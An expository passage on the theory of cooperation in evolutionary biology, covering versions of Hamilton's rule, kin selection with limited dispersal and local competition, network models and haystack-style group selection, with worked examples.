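Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, replaces the single number with what he calls a population structure profile. For a rare cooperator in a population of defectors, the profile lists the probabilities u₁, u₂, … uₙ of being in a group with one cooperator, two cooperators and so on up to n. If π_C(i) is the fitness of a cooperator in a group with i cooperators, and π_D(0) is the fitness of a defector among defectors, then cooperators can invade when

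u₁π_C(1) + u₂π_C(2) + … + uₙπ_C(n) > π_D(0).

A second profile describes the groups that a rare defector encounters in a population of cooperators. R can be calculated from the first profile as the average of (i − 1)/(n − 1), but that profile cannot be recovered from R.

For instance, suppose cooperators are rare in two populations with groups of four. In the first, every cooperator has exactly one other cooperator in its group. In the second, two-thirds of the cooperators are alone among defectors and the rest are in groups made up only of cooperators. R is 1/3 in both populations. If c is 0.1 and a recipient gets a benefit of 0.6 only when all three partners help, cooperators invade the second population but not the first. If help from one partner is enough, they invade both, and do much better in the first.

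### Whether Hamilton's rule can fail

Biologists disagree about whether such cases break Hamilton's rule. Some say the rule is as general as natural selection, while others say it almost never applies. According to van Veelen, the two groups mean different things by b and c.

Under the counterfactual method, the cost is what an individual would gain by defecting instead, and the benefit is what its partners would lose if it did. When these amounts depend on who the partners are, one averages them over the population. Under the regression method, one fits a linear equation to the fitness of all individuals. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* describes the standard version, in which fitness depends on an individual's own gene frequency and on the average gene frequency of its social partners. The slope for the individual's own gene frequency is −c, and the slope for its partners' average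 is b.

The example with c = 1, b = 2, d = 1 and R = 0.25 shows how the methods differ. The actual advantage in the table is cooperators' average fitness minus defectors' average fitness.

| Cooperators in the population | Actual advantage | Regression b and c | Regression Rb − c | Counterfactual b and c | Counterfactual Rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.175 | 2.26 and 0.74 | −0.175 | 2.10 and 0.90 | −0.375 |
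| 33.3% | 0 | 2.40 and 0.60 | 0 | 2.33 and 0.67 | −0.083 |
| 36% | +0.020 | 2.42 and 0.58 | +0.020 | 2.36 and 0.64 | −0.050 |
| 60% | +0.200 | 2.56 and 0.44 | +0.200 | 2.60 and 0.40 | +0.250 |

The regression version is necessarily right in every row, because its slopes are fitted to the same fitnesses that produce the change. The counterfactual version fails at 36 per cent, where it predicts that cooperators will decline although they are spreading.

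In this example, the rule fails only between 33.3 and 40 per cent cooperators, and selection soon moves the population out of that range. Van Veelen found the same in many games where each additional cooperator is worth more than the last, and concluded that nobody would observe a violation in a population that has settled. With diminishing returns, however, a population can settle where the rule fails. In the example with d = −1, it settles at one-third cooperators, where the counterfactual Rb − c is +0.13 instead of zero. In one of van Veelen's own examples, with larger groups and a benefit that grows with the square root of the share of cooperators, the population settles at 47.3 per cent cooperators, where the rule gives +0.113.

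A weakness of the regression version of Hamilton's rule is that there can be more than one for the same population. Suppose both siblings and cousins affect an individual's fitness. A researcher can fit an equation with siblings only, or one with siblings and cousins, and get different costs and benefits. Both resulting versions of the rule will agree with the direction of selection, so the researcher cannot use that agreement to determine which equation describes the animals.

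This is a problem for field tests of Hamilton's rule. A 2014 survey by Andrew Bourke covered 12 explicit tests, all of which estimated costs and benefits with linear models. Four reported apparent violations, which van Veelen argues must be spurious. One likely cause is that researchers estimated relatedness from genetic markers instead of from the cooperative trait itself, and in a small sample the two estimates can differ. A real test would need the counterfactual definitions of costs and benefits and a statistical model that allows for nonlinear effects and interactions.

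### Van Veelen's general version

In his 2025 paper, van Veelen proposes keeping the regression method but fitting whatever equation suits the case. Let x be an individual's own score for cooperation and y its partner's, each between 0 and 1. The fitness equation may contain any terms of the form xᵏyˡ, as long as it includes a constant and a term for x alone. Cooperation then spreads if

the sum of all r_{k,l}·b_{k,l} > c,

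where b_{k,l} is the coefficient of xᵏyˡ in the fitness equation and r_{k,l} is the covariance of x with xᵏyˡ, divided by the variance of x. The coefficient of x itself supplies −c.

With only y added, r_{0,1} is R and the rule is Rb > c. Adding the product xy brings in r_{1,1}, which equals R + (1 − R)p. This gives the rule that David Queller published in 1985 for pairs with an extra benefit d. If each member of a pair either cooperates or defects, no further terms are possible, because powers of 0 and 1 are still 0 and 1. Higher powers matter when individuals contribute varying amounts. Van Veelen also extends the rule to larger groups.

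All these rules give the correct direction of selection, even those with too few terms. Van Veelen argues against the shorter versions by analogy. One could describe a social trait without a benefit term by lumping the help from partners into a single net effect of the gene. This description would also be correct in every generation, but biologists reject it because it hides the help. Van Veelen argues that, for the same reason, they should not hide an interaction between partners inside b and c. A sign that a term is missing is that b and c, which are supposed to be constant, change with the make-up of the population while the game stays the same, as they do in the regression columns of the table.

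eLife published the anonymous reviews and van Veelen's answers alongside *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. The most hostile reviewer objected that Hamilton's rule is already general and exact, so the paper was correcting an approximation that did not exist. Van Veelen answered that he had never called the classical rule an approximation, and had said throughout that it always gives the correct direction of selection. His version is more general in that it allows a wider range of fitness equations. After reading the revision, another reviewer, who had criticised the paper on other grounds, agreed with him on this point.

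The hostile reviewer also complained that Smith, Van Dyken and Zee had already extended the rule with extra terms in an experiment on the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, published in 2010. Van Veelen conceded that he should discuss it, but said that their problem was different from his. They fitted curves to show how fitness changes with the frequency of cooperators. An interaction between partners can require an extra term even when the fitnesses of cooperators and defectors are straight lines plotted against that frequency. Van Veelen uses a pair of graphs to show that the interaction makes these lines no longer parallel.

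The second reviewer doubted that real populations have a "true" model for statistics to uncover. Van Veelen replied that all classical statistics involves reasoning about a process that generated the data, and that uncertainty about that process means uncertainty about which rule to choose. On wording, he conceded that his "generalized" Price equation, in its covariance form, applies to no more cases than the original. The first reviewer accepted the argument but expected it to be hard to use, since field biologists rarely manage to estimate even the three quantities in the ordinary rule. Van Veelen agreed that broad comparisons, such as whether more closely related groups cooperate more, may be little affected.

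Researchers still disagree about the purpose of such an equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, values Price's equation mainly as a general theory of selection and only secondarily as a way to predict change. A rule that always has the same form serves that purpose well. Van Veelen wants the terms to describe the interaction, and his argument is stronger for someone trying to find out why a particular behaviour spreads. For an others-only good with proportional benefits, the choice makes no difference, because the extra terms are zero and b and c are constants.

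In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary that welcomes the new rule, Allen (2025) points out that the rule, like the linear regression version, does not predict the outcome of selection. The user has to supply the change before fitting the equation. Even a complete account of how fitness depends on an individual's own behaviour and its partner's gives only the mix of types in the next generation. As van Veelen notes, it does not determine who will be paired with whom in that generation, so R has to come from a separate account of how partners come together.

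## Kin selection through common descent and limited dispersal

Relatives carry copies of the same genes because they inherited them from shared ancestors. A cooperator surrounded by relatives therefore has more cooperators among its partners than a defector does, even if nobody can tell the two types apart. Kin selection depends on this association, which can arise when individuals interact within families or when offspring settle close to their parents. But neighbours who help each other often also compete for the same places, and in the simplest models that competition cancels the whole benefit of living among relatives.

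### Relatedness from family trees

In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher considered how insects could evolve a nasty taste, given that a predator has to bite one before it learns to avoid the rest. In a passage that Frank quotes, Fisher suggested that nearby larvae would probably be the victim's brothers and sisters.

J. B. S. Haldane illustrated the idea with numbers in 1955, as Birch recounts in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*. He imagined a rare gene that makes its carriers jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning themselves. If the child is the carrier's own child or sibling, it has an even chance of carrying the gene, so rescues save five copies for every copy lost. For a nephew the ratio is two and a half to one, and for a first cousin once removed, rescues lose more copies than they save. Haldane thought such genes could spread only in small populations,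 where most children would be close relatives of the rescuer.

Hamilton removed that restriction in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). He defined relatedness as the expected fraction of a relative's genes that are copies of the individual's own, inherited from a common ancestor. An animal has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and passes one of them at random to each offspring. Two full siblings therefore received the same copy from their mother with probability 1/2, and likewise from their father, so on average half of their copies match and their relatedness is 1/2. Half siblings share only one parent, so only one of the two copies can match, and it does so half the time. Their relatedness is 1/4, while clones match at every gene and have a relatedness of 1.

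| Relative | Both copies match | One copy matches | Relatedness | Help pays if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 0 | 1 | c |
| Full sibling | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2c |
| Half sibling | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4c |
| First cousin | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 8c |

The last column applies Hamilton's rule to an others-only good whose recipients all have the same relatedness to the contributor. The result is the same whether one full sibling receives the whole benefit or ten full siblings share it.

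Hamilton split the effect of helping a relative into two parts to show why this fraction, r, is the right measure of assortment. A fraction r of the extra reproduction goes to copies of the helper's own genes. The remaining 1 − r, which he called the "diluting effect", works like help given to random partners. This split also explains why a gene for helping gains no advantage from being common. When the gene is common, a helper's relatives are likely to carry it, but so is everyone else.

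In the one-parent models used so far, all offspring of the same mother are clones, so R is the probability that two members of a group have the same mother. For Wilson's insect larvae, with e eggs per mother and n larvae on a patch, R is (e − 1)/(n − 1). Substituting this into Rb > c gives the condition he found.

Relatedness calculated from a family tree is an approximation when selection is acting on the gene in question. Hamilton noted that the approximation is accurate when selection is slow, and that it fails for a new mutation because the first carrier's siblings may or may not have the mutation. This stops mattering after a few generations.

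### Recognising relatives and staying near home

Family trees give the relatedness between two individuals, but kin selection also requires help to reach relatives. Hamilton described two ways this could happen. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), he imagined an animal that helps all its neighbours, with no net effect on its inclusive fitness. If it learned to recognise its close relatives and helped only them, its inclusive fitness would rise, so selection should favour the ability to discriminate. Being more generous near its own nest than far away could have a similar effect, even if the animal recognised no one.

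Hamilton's best evidence on kin recognition came from parents. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching, but drive them away by the end of the first week, when chicks begin to wander between nests. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise their young within four days, while noddies, which are terns that nest in trees, never do. Herring gulls are also poor at recognising their own eggs, which stay in the nest. Hamilton admitted that his examples for more distant relatives were "few and feeble". He also considered genes that recognise copies of themselves in others, regardless of kinship.

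Kin selection can also work without kin discrimination. If organisms seldom move far from their birthplace, their neighbours will tend to be relatives, so help given to every neighbour will go mostly to kin. Hamilton called such populations "viscous" and predicted that helping would be most common and most highly developed in the most viscous species. Biologists had high hopes for this mechanism because it could apply to bacteria and plants as well as to birds.

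Hamilton had already noted in 1964 that selection slows down when a population consists of batches of fixed size, each with a fixed amount of reproduction to share out. He credited the point to Haldane, who had written about embryos competing in the same womb. By 1971 he thought that a population without long-range migration or room to expand was "rather hostile to altruism", but nobody worked out how hostile for another two decades.

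### Taylor's island model

*Altruism in viscous populations* (1992), by Peter Taylor, modelled altruism under limited dispersal after Wilson and two colleagues had found in grid simulations that limited dispersal made no difference to altruism. Taylor's model has infinitely many patches, each with n breeding females. The females interact, produce many offspring and die. A fraction m of the offspring disperses to distant patches, and the rest stay. All the young on a patch, both locals and immigrants, then compete for its n breeding places. The model assumes that the costs and benefits of altruism are small compared with the total number of offspring.

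The simplest version has one parent per offspring. Let R_o be the relatedness between two different breeders on a patch, and R_w the average relatedness of a breeder to everyone on the patch, including itself. Two breeders are related only if both of them stayed on the patch where they were born, which has probability (1 − m)². In that case they are two random offspring of the previous breeders. They may even have the same mother, so their average relatedness is R_w. Hence

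R_o = (1 − m)²R_w.

A breeder makes up 1/n of its patch, so

R_w = 1/n + R_o(n − 1)/n.

Solving the two equations gives R_w = 1/(n − (n − 1)(1 − m)²). With four breeders and a fifth of the offspring dispersing, R_w is 0.48 and R_o is 0.31. If all offspring competed in one common pool, as they did in the previous sections, an others-only good would spread if its benefit exceeded 3.25 times the cost.

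In this model, however, the offspring compete on their patches. One contribution adds b offspring to the contributor's neighbours and subtracts c from its own, for a net increase of b − c. The number of breeding places stays the same, so each additional offspring that gets a place takes it from another. The full account for an others-only good is:

| Effect of the contribution | Number of offspring | Relatedness to the contributor |
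|---|---|---|
| The contributor has fewer offspring | −c | 1 |
| Its neighbours have more | +b | R_o |
| Other offspring born on the patch lose places | −(b − c)(1 − m)² | R_w |

The factor (1 − m)² in the last row appears because an additional offspring competes at home only if it stays, with probability 1 − m, and the rival it displaces was born on the same patch with probability 1 − m. Any other rival is unrelated to the contributor and can be left out. Adding up the rows, each weighted by relatedness, gives

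−c + bR_o − (b − c)(1 − m)²R_w.

Since (1 − m)²R_w is equal to R_o, this becomes

−c + bR_o − (b − c)R_o = −c(1 − R_o).

The result is negative whenever contributing has a cost and the breeders are not all identical. It does not depend on the benefit b, because the neighbours' extra offspring take places from other local young, who are just as likely to be the contributor's relatives. Two breeders are related only if neither dispersed, and an extra offspring displaces a relative only if neither it nor its rival dispersed. More dispersal therefore reduces help to kin and competition among kin by the same factor.

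For groups of four and a benefit of five times the cost, the sums look like this, with everything measured in units of c:

| Share of offspring dispersing | R_o | Gain from neighbours' extra offspring | Loss from local competition | Net effect, including the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.95 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 1.54 | 1.23 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 2.58 | 2.06 | −0.48 |

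The net effect becomes less negative as dispersal falls, because the contributor's relatives take some of the places that its missing offspring would have occupied, but the effect can never become positive.

Taylor analysed a whole-group good, for which the same accounting gives b/n > c. This is also the condition for weak altruism in randomly formed groups, and it doesn't depend on m. He obtained the same condition for species with two parents, including those, such as ants and bees, whose males develop from unfertilised eggs. Strong positive assortment therefore doesn't always help strong altruism evolve. The condition Rb > c is correct if b and c count offspring that go on to breed, but not if they count newborns, because many newborns will be displaced by their own relatives.

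A second paper, *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment* (1992), extends the result from patches to lattices, where each site holds one breeder and offspring land on nearby sites in any fixed pattern. Taylor distinguished between how likely neighbours are to share genes (genetic closeness) and how much their offspring compete (competitive closeness). On a uniform lattice with no room for growth, the two balance exactly, and selection depends only on an individual's effect on its own reproduction.

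### Helping before dispersal

Taylor pointed out that the balance fails if the young help each other just before they disperse, because they are then still among their siblings. Many of them will soon leave for places where they will compete with strangers.

Suppose that broods are so large that a young contributor's share of its own contribution is negligible. Its relatedness to the other young on the patch is then R_w, not R_o, but the competition among relatives that follows is the same as before. The condition becomes

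−c + bR_w − (b − c)(1 − m)²R_w > 0,

which simplifies to b > nc. With four mothers per patch, strong altruism spreads if the benefit is more than four times the cost.

The result again does not depend on the dispersal rate. Even if every offspring later leaves, two young on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. In this case common descent produces the assortment without any contribution from limited dispersal.

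### Adults that survive

Taylor's model also assumes that all adults die after breeding. Several simulations on lattices had found more altruism than the cancellation result allowed, and in many of them adults could survive and offspring could settle only in places left by the dead. *Overlapping generations can promote altruistic behavior* (Taylor and Irwin, 2000) then relaxed the assumption by giving each breeder a probability s of surviving and keeping its place.

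Surviving adults get no further chance to disperse, so they and their offspring accumulate on the same patch. With n = 4, m = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the relatedness between two breeders is 0.42, while the offspring displaced by an additional competitor have an average relatedness to the contributor of only 0.36, counting strangers as zero. This difference makes altruism possible. It disappears when no adults survive, because both figures are then 0.31.

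Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014), in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, express the result as a "scaled relatedness", written κ, which discounts relatedness for local competition. For this model,

κ = 2s(1 − m) / (n[2 − m(1 − s)] + 2s(1 − m)),

and an others-only good spreads if κb > c. When s is zero, κ is zero, as Taylor found.

The effect is modest. With n = 4 and m = 0.2, the benefit has to be more than 10.5 times the cost if half the adults survive, whereas relatedness alone would imply that 2.4 times is enough. If nine in ten survive, the benefit has to be more than 6.5 times the cost. Even with very long lives and hardly any dispersal, κ never rises above 1/(n + 1), so in groups of four the benefit must always be more than five times the cost.

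The effect of help also depends on whether it increases the number of offspring, as assumed so far, or keeps neighbours alive. A neighbour who is saved still occupies a place on the contributor's own patch, whereas some additional offspring would have left. Taylor and Irwin found that help with survival does worse than it would in a fully mixed population. The same accounting shows that an others-only good that improves survival can never spread. In the example, the displaced offspring have an average relatedness of 0.45 to the contributor, compared with 0.42 for the neighbours kept alive, so saving a neighbour would lower the contributor's genetic success even if the contributor sacrificed nothing. *Evolution of altruism in stepping-stone populations* reports the same pattern for one- and two-dimensional lattices, where overlapping generations promote altruism and help that increases offspring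 does better than help that improves survival.

### Helping locally and competing widely

Both exceptions work because contributors are more closely related to those they help than to those who lose out. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* treats this as the general requirement and notes that descriptions of kin selection often omit it. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) accounts for it by measuring relatedness against local competitors instead of the whole population, and with this measure Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer.

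A formula by Andy Gardner and Stuart West shows how much the scale of competition matters. Let a be the extent to which additional survivors on a patch intensify competition for places there. For help among the young on a patch, the condition is

c/b < (R_w − aR_w) / (1 − aR_w).

If competition is entirely local, a is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so no benefit is large enough. If competition is entirely global, a is 0 and the condition is R_w b > c. With R_w = 0.5, the benefit must be more than twice the cost under global competition, more than three times the cost when a is 0.5, and more than eleven times when a is 0.9. In Taylor's model a is (1 − m)², and the formula gives his condition b > nc.

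Having more individuals disperse lowers a, but it also lowers R_w, so it does not help altruism evolve in Taylor's model. In *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding*, Gardner and West proposed that relatives could leave together instead. A bud of relatives that founds a new group stays as closely related as before but no longer competes with those left behind. In *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*, Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009) found support in bacteria both for the two effects of individual dispersal cancelling out and for budding as a way to avoid this.

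Individuals can also respond to crowding. In *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (2022), Kanwal and Gardner let the young help each other survive and then decide whether to leave on the basis of how many others are on the patch. A fraction x of those who leave die on the way. Selection favours a simple policy: every patch keeps the same number of young at home, and the surplus goes elsewhere. An altruistic patch has more survivors but no more local competitors than any other patch, so a falls to zero. The only remaining drawback is that some of the surplus die on the journey, and the condition becomes

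c/b < (R_w − x²) / (1 − x²).

When each patch has four breeders and half of all dispersers die, about 23 per cent of the young disperse, R_w is 0.58, and altruism needs a benefit of only 2.3 times the cost. If dispersal did not respond to crowding, the benefit would have to be four times the cost. In this model, unlike Taylor's, populations that disperse less evolve more altruism. Kanwal and Gardner confirmed this in simulations of 50,000 breeders, in which both dispersal and altruism evolved for 20,000 generations. The same equations show that altruism does worse than in Taylor's model if individuals prefer crowded patches, as they might if living near others protected them.

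### Room to grow

A patch can also keep its additional offspring without harming anyone if it has space for them. Taylor called this capacity "elasticity" and identified it as the only thing that could weaken the effect of local competition on a uniform lattice. He doubted that it could last. A rich patch eventually fills up, so a gene for altruism would have to keep reaching new patches with room to expand.

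Alizon and Taylor (2008), in *Empty sites can promote altruistic behavior*, built a model in which room for additional offspring never runs out. Each patch has a fixed number of sites, some of which are empty. Breeders die at a constant rate, and a patch's empty sites fill faster when more offspring compete there. The last assumption is crucial because if sites filled at a fixed rate, one breeder's additional offspring would only lower the chances of other offspring, and empty sites would not help.

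Dispersal also evolves to an all-or-nothing pattern. In patches of ten sites, all offspring stay when five or fewer sites are occupied, and all leave when six or more are. In the fuller patches, an altruist that helps one patch-mate does well if relatedness times b exceeds c, with no correction for local competition. In the emptier patches, altruism carries a small penalty because filling a site crowds the patch and reduces everyone's prospects. Altruism does best when exactly six sites are occupied, because relatedness is still high, most such patches having recently grown from five, and the additional offspring all leave.

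The total population in this model is constant, so growth in one place must be matched by deaths elsewhere. Alizon and Taylor describe this as local reproduction with global regulation. Altruists gain because most of the deaths that offset their growth occur among unrelated individuals.

Differences in dispersal between the sexes can tip the balance for or against altruism. If sons disperse more widely than daughters, brothers compete less with each other than sisters do, so altruism evolves more easily between brothers. Taylor also modelled a row of plants whose ovules stay put while some of their pollen moves one site to the left or right. Helping immediate neighbours can increase a plant's inclusive fitness when nearly all the pollen moves, but reduces it when nearly all the pollen stays. Helping plants two or more sites away always reduces inclusive fitness, even if it does not directly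 lower the helper's own reproduction.

### Fixed networks

The same issues arise when individuals occupy fixed positions in a network and interact only with the k neighbours to which they are connected. In the best-known model, a cooperator pays c and its neighbours share b. Cooperation is favoured if

b/c > k,

provided that selection is weak and the network is much larger than any neighbourhood. With two neighbours the benefit must be more than twice the cost, and with eight it must be more than eight times the cost. *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* calls this mechanism network reciprocity and lists it separately from kin selection. But nobody in the model reciprocates anything, and neighbours tend to be relatives because offspring settle next to their parents. Grafen (2007), in *Cyclical Altruism*, accordingly analyses cooperation on a network with the tools of kin selection,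 working out costs and benefits first and relatedness second.

The rule holds only if, at each step, a randomly chosen individual dies first and its neighbours then compete for the empty site, with higher payoffs giving better odds. If a parent is instead chosen first from the whole population, again with better odds for higher payoffs, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection does not favour cooperation, however large b is.

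A ring, in which everyone has two neighbours, shows why. Suppose that a long row of cooperators borders on a long row of defectors, with c = 1 and b = 3, so that each cooperator gives 1.5 to either side. The payoffs around the border are:

| | Cooperator inside its row | Cooperator at the border | Defector at the border | Defector inside its row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

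If the cooperator at the border dies, a cooperator with a payoff of 2 competes for the empty site against a defector with 1.5. If the defector at the border dies, a cooperator with 0.5 competes against a defector with 0. The cooperator is more likely to win each contest, so cooperators tend to spread. In general, the first contest favours the cooperator if b − c > b/2, and the second if b/2 − c > 0. Both conditions simplify to b > 2c, the rule for k = 2.

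When the parent is chosen first, the border moves only if one of the two individuals next to it reproduces across it. The defector there has a payoff of 1.5 and the cooperator 0.5. The difference is always exactly c, because both have one cooperating neighbour. Cooperators inside the row reproduce often, but their offspring only replace other cooperators. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, give the same explanation, that cooperators cannot export the benefits of their cooperation under this rule.

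The difference again depends on who competes with whom. When a death comes first, the rivals for the empty site are two steps apart, while help travels only one step. When a birth comes first, the offspring displaces one of its parent's immediate neighbours, who are also the ones the parent helps. *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* (Grafen and Archetti, 2008) uses "circles of compensation" to measure how far the effects of crowding extend from an individual. It uses them to explain the effects of the order of birth and death and of overlapping generations, and why gifts of offspring differ from gifts of survival.

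Neither order of events obviously describes a real population. A forest in which seedlings compete for the gap left by a fallen tree resembles the version that permits cooperation. But knowing how many neighbours the members of a species have is not enough to justify applying the rule b/c > k to it.

### Simulations with and without a return to the producer

All sites in these networks are occupied. In *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) simulated a lattice on which sites can stay empty, and compared goods that return a share to the producer with goods that don't.

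In the main version of the model, each individual produces some amount of a public good, which spreads equally over its own site and the eight neighbouring sites. A unit of the good is worth 10 to whoever receives it, so a producer gets back 10/9, or about 1.1, for each unit it makes. Production is strongly altruistic if a unit costs more than that. Individuals with too little of the good around them cannot reproduce, and small mutations change how much offspring produce.

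When a unit cost 1.5 or less, production evolved towards the maximum, even at costs slightly above 1.1, because high producers clustered together. When it cost between 2 and 3, production fell to the minimum needed for survival, roughly as the network rule would suggest. Above 3, production rose again, and the population split into a high-producing lineage and a smaller one that produced almost nothing.

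The two lineages formed waves that travelled across the lattice. High producers expanded into empty space at the front, where the most productive reproduced fastest. Non-producers invaded them from behind and died out locally once no producers were left, leaving empty space for the next wave of producers. The higher the cost, the faster the non-producers advanced and the more space they left behind. Cooperation persisted even at a cost of 4.5, where the benefit was 2.2 times the cost, far below the factor of eight in the network rule.

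Colizzi and Hogeweg then removed the producer's own share and found no qualitative difference, and the population again split into a productive and a selfish lineage. The share made a difference only when they mixed the population thoroughly. Then, at low costs, producers who received a share evolved to produce the maximum, while those who received none went extinct.

Room to grow also supports altruism in the waves, but here defectors create that room. The waves require that the number of individuals can vary and that none can reproduce without some cooperation nearby. The first assumption is true of most populations. The second fits yeast that must digest sucrose outside the cell, or bacteria that need siderophores where iron is scarce, but not organisms that merely do better with help. The lattice must also be much larger than the waves, because the populations survive only if new waves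 keep forming while others die out.

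## Groups that last, split and compete

In the waves that Colizzi and Hogeweg simulated, clusters of cooperators grew and clusters of defectors died out, although no boundaries separated the clusters. Other models divide the population into distinct groups that last for several generations, split when they grow, or disappear. Such groups can create the assortment that strong altruism needs even if their founders come together at random.

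### The haystack model

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so that their population does not exhaust its food. John Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, answered him with a small model of selection between groups. Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 8* describes the model, in which an imaginary species of mouse lives entirely in haystacks. One fertilised female colonises each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population and start again in new haystacks. Some mice are timid and others are aggressive. Haystacks with only timid mice produce the most offspring, but aggressive mice completely take over any haystack with both types before the mice leave.

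Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, works through an equivalent version in which mice reproduce without mating and two random founders settle each haystack. Suppose a haystack with at least one aggressive founder sends out r mice in all, and a haystack with two timid founders sends out F times as many. Each founder then has this many descendants:

| | Timid co-founder | Aggressive co-founder |
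|---|---|---|
| Timid founder | Fr/2 | 0 |
| Aggressive founder | r | r/2 |

If a share p of the founders are timid, a timid mouse has pFr/2 descendants on average and an aggressive one has (1 + p)r/2. Timid mice therefore spread only if p exceeds 1/(F − 1). If all-timid haystacks are three times as productive as the others, timid mice must start as more than half of the population to spread. If they are no more than twice as productive, timid mice always die out.

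In Maynard Smith's haystack model, the founding female and her mate bring four copies of the gene into the haystack. Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 9* calls it especially biased to assume that a single aggressive copy is enough to eliminate all the timid ones. The model therefore shows how group selection fares against the strongest possible selection within groups, but not what happens when cooperators in mixed groups decline more slowly.

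### Two generations in the same groups

Fletcher and Zwick (2004), in *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups*, found that strong altruism can spread if random groups stay together for more than one generation. An others-only game with founding pairs illustrates how this happens when half the population cooperates, c is 1 and b is 4. Baseline fitness is 2 instead of 1 so that groups can grow.

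In a pair of cooperators, each has 2 − 1 + 4 = 5 offspring. In a mixed pair, the cooperator has 1 and the defector has 6. Two defectors have 2 each. The offspring stay in their group and play the same game, with each contribution split among the other members. In the group of ten cooperators produced by the first pair, everyone has 5 offspring again. In the group of one cooperator and six defectors produced by the mixed pair, the cooperator has 1 offspring and the defectors have 16 between them.

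| Founding pair | Pairs out of 4 | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 1 | 10 cooperators | 50 cooperators |
| One of each | 2 | 2 cooperators, 12 defectors | 2 cooperators, 32 defectors |
| Two defectors | 1 | 4 defectors | 8 defectors |
| All | 4 | 12 cooperators, 16 defectors | 52 cooperators, 40 defectors |

The cooperators' share falls from 1/2 to 3/7 (about 0.43) in the first generation, then rises to 13/23 (about 0.57) in the second, which is higher than where it started.

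Cooperators need R to exceed c/b, which is 0.25. R is 0 when the pairs form. After one generation, ten of the twelve cooperators have only cooperators as partners and the other two have only defectors, so on average 5/6 of a cooperator's partners are cooperators. Twelve of the sixteen defectors have one cooperator among six partners and the other four have none, so the average for defectors is 1/8. R is therefore 5/6 − 1/8, or about 0.71.

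Common descent accounts for part of this assortment. If helping had no effect on fitness, each founder would have two offspring, and each member of the resulting groups of four would have one sibling among its three partners. R would then be 1/3, which is already enough. The rest of the assortment comes from the first round of help. Pairs of cooperators had the most offspring, so most cooperators live in groups without defectors.

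Bergstrom explains such results by the game between the founders. He proves that when founders meet at random, cooperators cannot persist if that game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. But the founders' game changes when groups last. In the example, a founder with a cooperating partner has 25 grand-offspring if it cooperates and 16 if it defects. With a defecting partner, it has 1 if it cooperates and 4 if it defects. Cooperating is now better with a cooperating partner, although it still leaves every individual with one fewer offspring of its own.

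When the groups dissolve after two generations and new pairs form at random, cooperators spread if their share is above 25 per cent and decline if it is below. Keeping the groups together for a third generation lowers this threshold to about 7 per cent. The threshold exists because a rare cooperator is almost always paired with a defector and leaves only one offspring, which has no sibling to help it.

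Larger families remove this obstacle. With a baseline fitness of 10, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 8, a lone cooperator paired with a defector has 9 offspring, while the defector has 18. The cooperator's offspring help each other as well as the defector's offspring, and the cooperator ends up with about 103 grand-offspring. A defector paired with another defector has 100, so cooperators can spread even when they are very rare.

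Fletcher and Zwick report that altruism can also spread in their models when it starts out rare, including with some migration between groups or with limits on population growth. It can even succeed when they rule out groups made up only of altruists, or when they exclude kin selection.

Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel studied longer-lasting groups in 1976, using a whole-group game. As Bergstrom recounts, they found that only weak altruism spreads if groups dissolve quickly. If groups last long enough and b exceeds c, a population of cooperators and a population of defectors are both stable. A defector that founds a group with cooperators does well at first, but its descendants take over the group, with no cooperators left to benefit them. By the time the group dissolves, it has produced less than the groups that had no defector.

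### When the groups have to mix again

A group of only cooperators can grow indefinitely without losing its cooperators, unless a defector joins or arises by mutation. In every other group, defectors eventually win. If all groups contain at least one defector, cooperators can gain only for a while.

Suppose there are two kinds of group, equally common, one founded by three cooperators and a defector and the other by one cooperator and three defectors. R is 0, as it was for the same mix in an earlier example. With a baseline fitness of 2, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 8, R has to exceed 0.125. If nobody moves between groups, the population changes like this:

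| Generations since founding | Cooperators in the first kind of group | Cooperators in the second | Cooperators overall | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 66% | 7% | 45% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 61% | 3% | 52% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 57% | 1% | 54% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.6% | 52% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.3% | 48% | – |

The cooperators' share falls in both kinds of group in every generation, but it rises overall in the second and third generations because the first kind of group grows much faster. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Fletcher and Zwick (2000) found it in simulations of cooperators and defectors in several separate populations, described in *Simpson's Paradox Can Emerge from the N-Player Prisoner's Dilemma*.

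The gain ends because the productive groups eventually contain almost everyone, including most of the defectors. Cooperators and defectors then have nearly the same partners, and R drops below 0.125. Cooperators enter the new pool at a higher share than before if the groups dissolve after two, three or four generations, but not if they dissolve after one or five.

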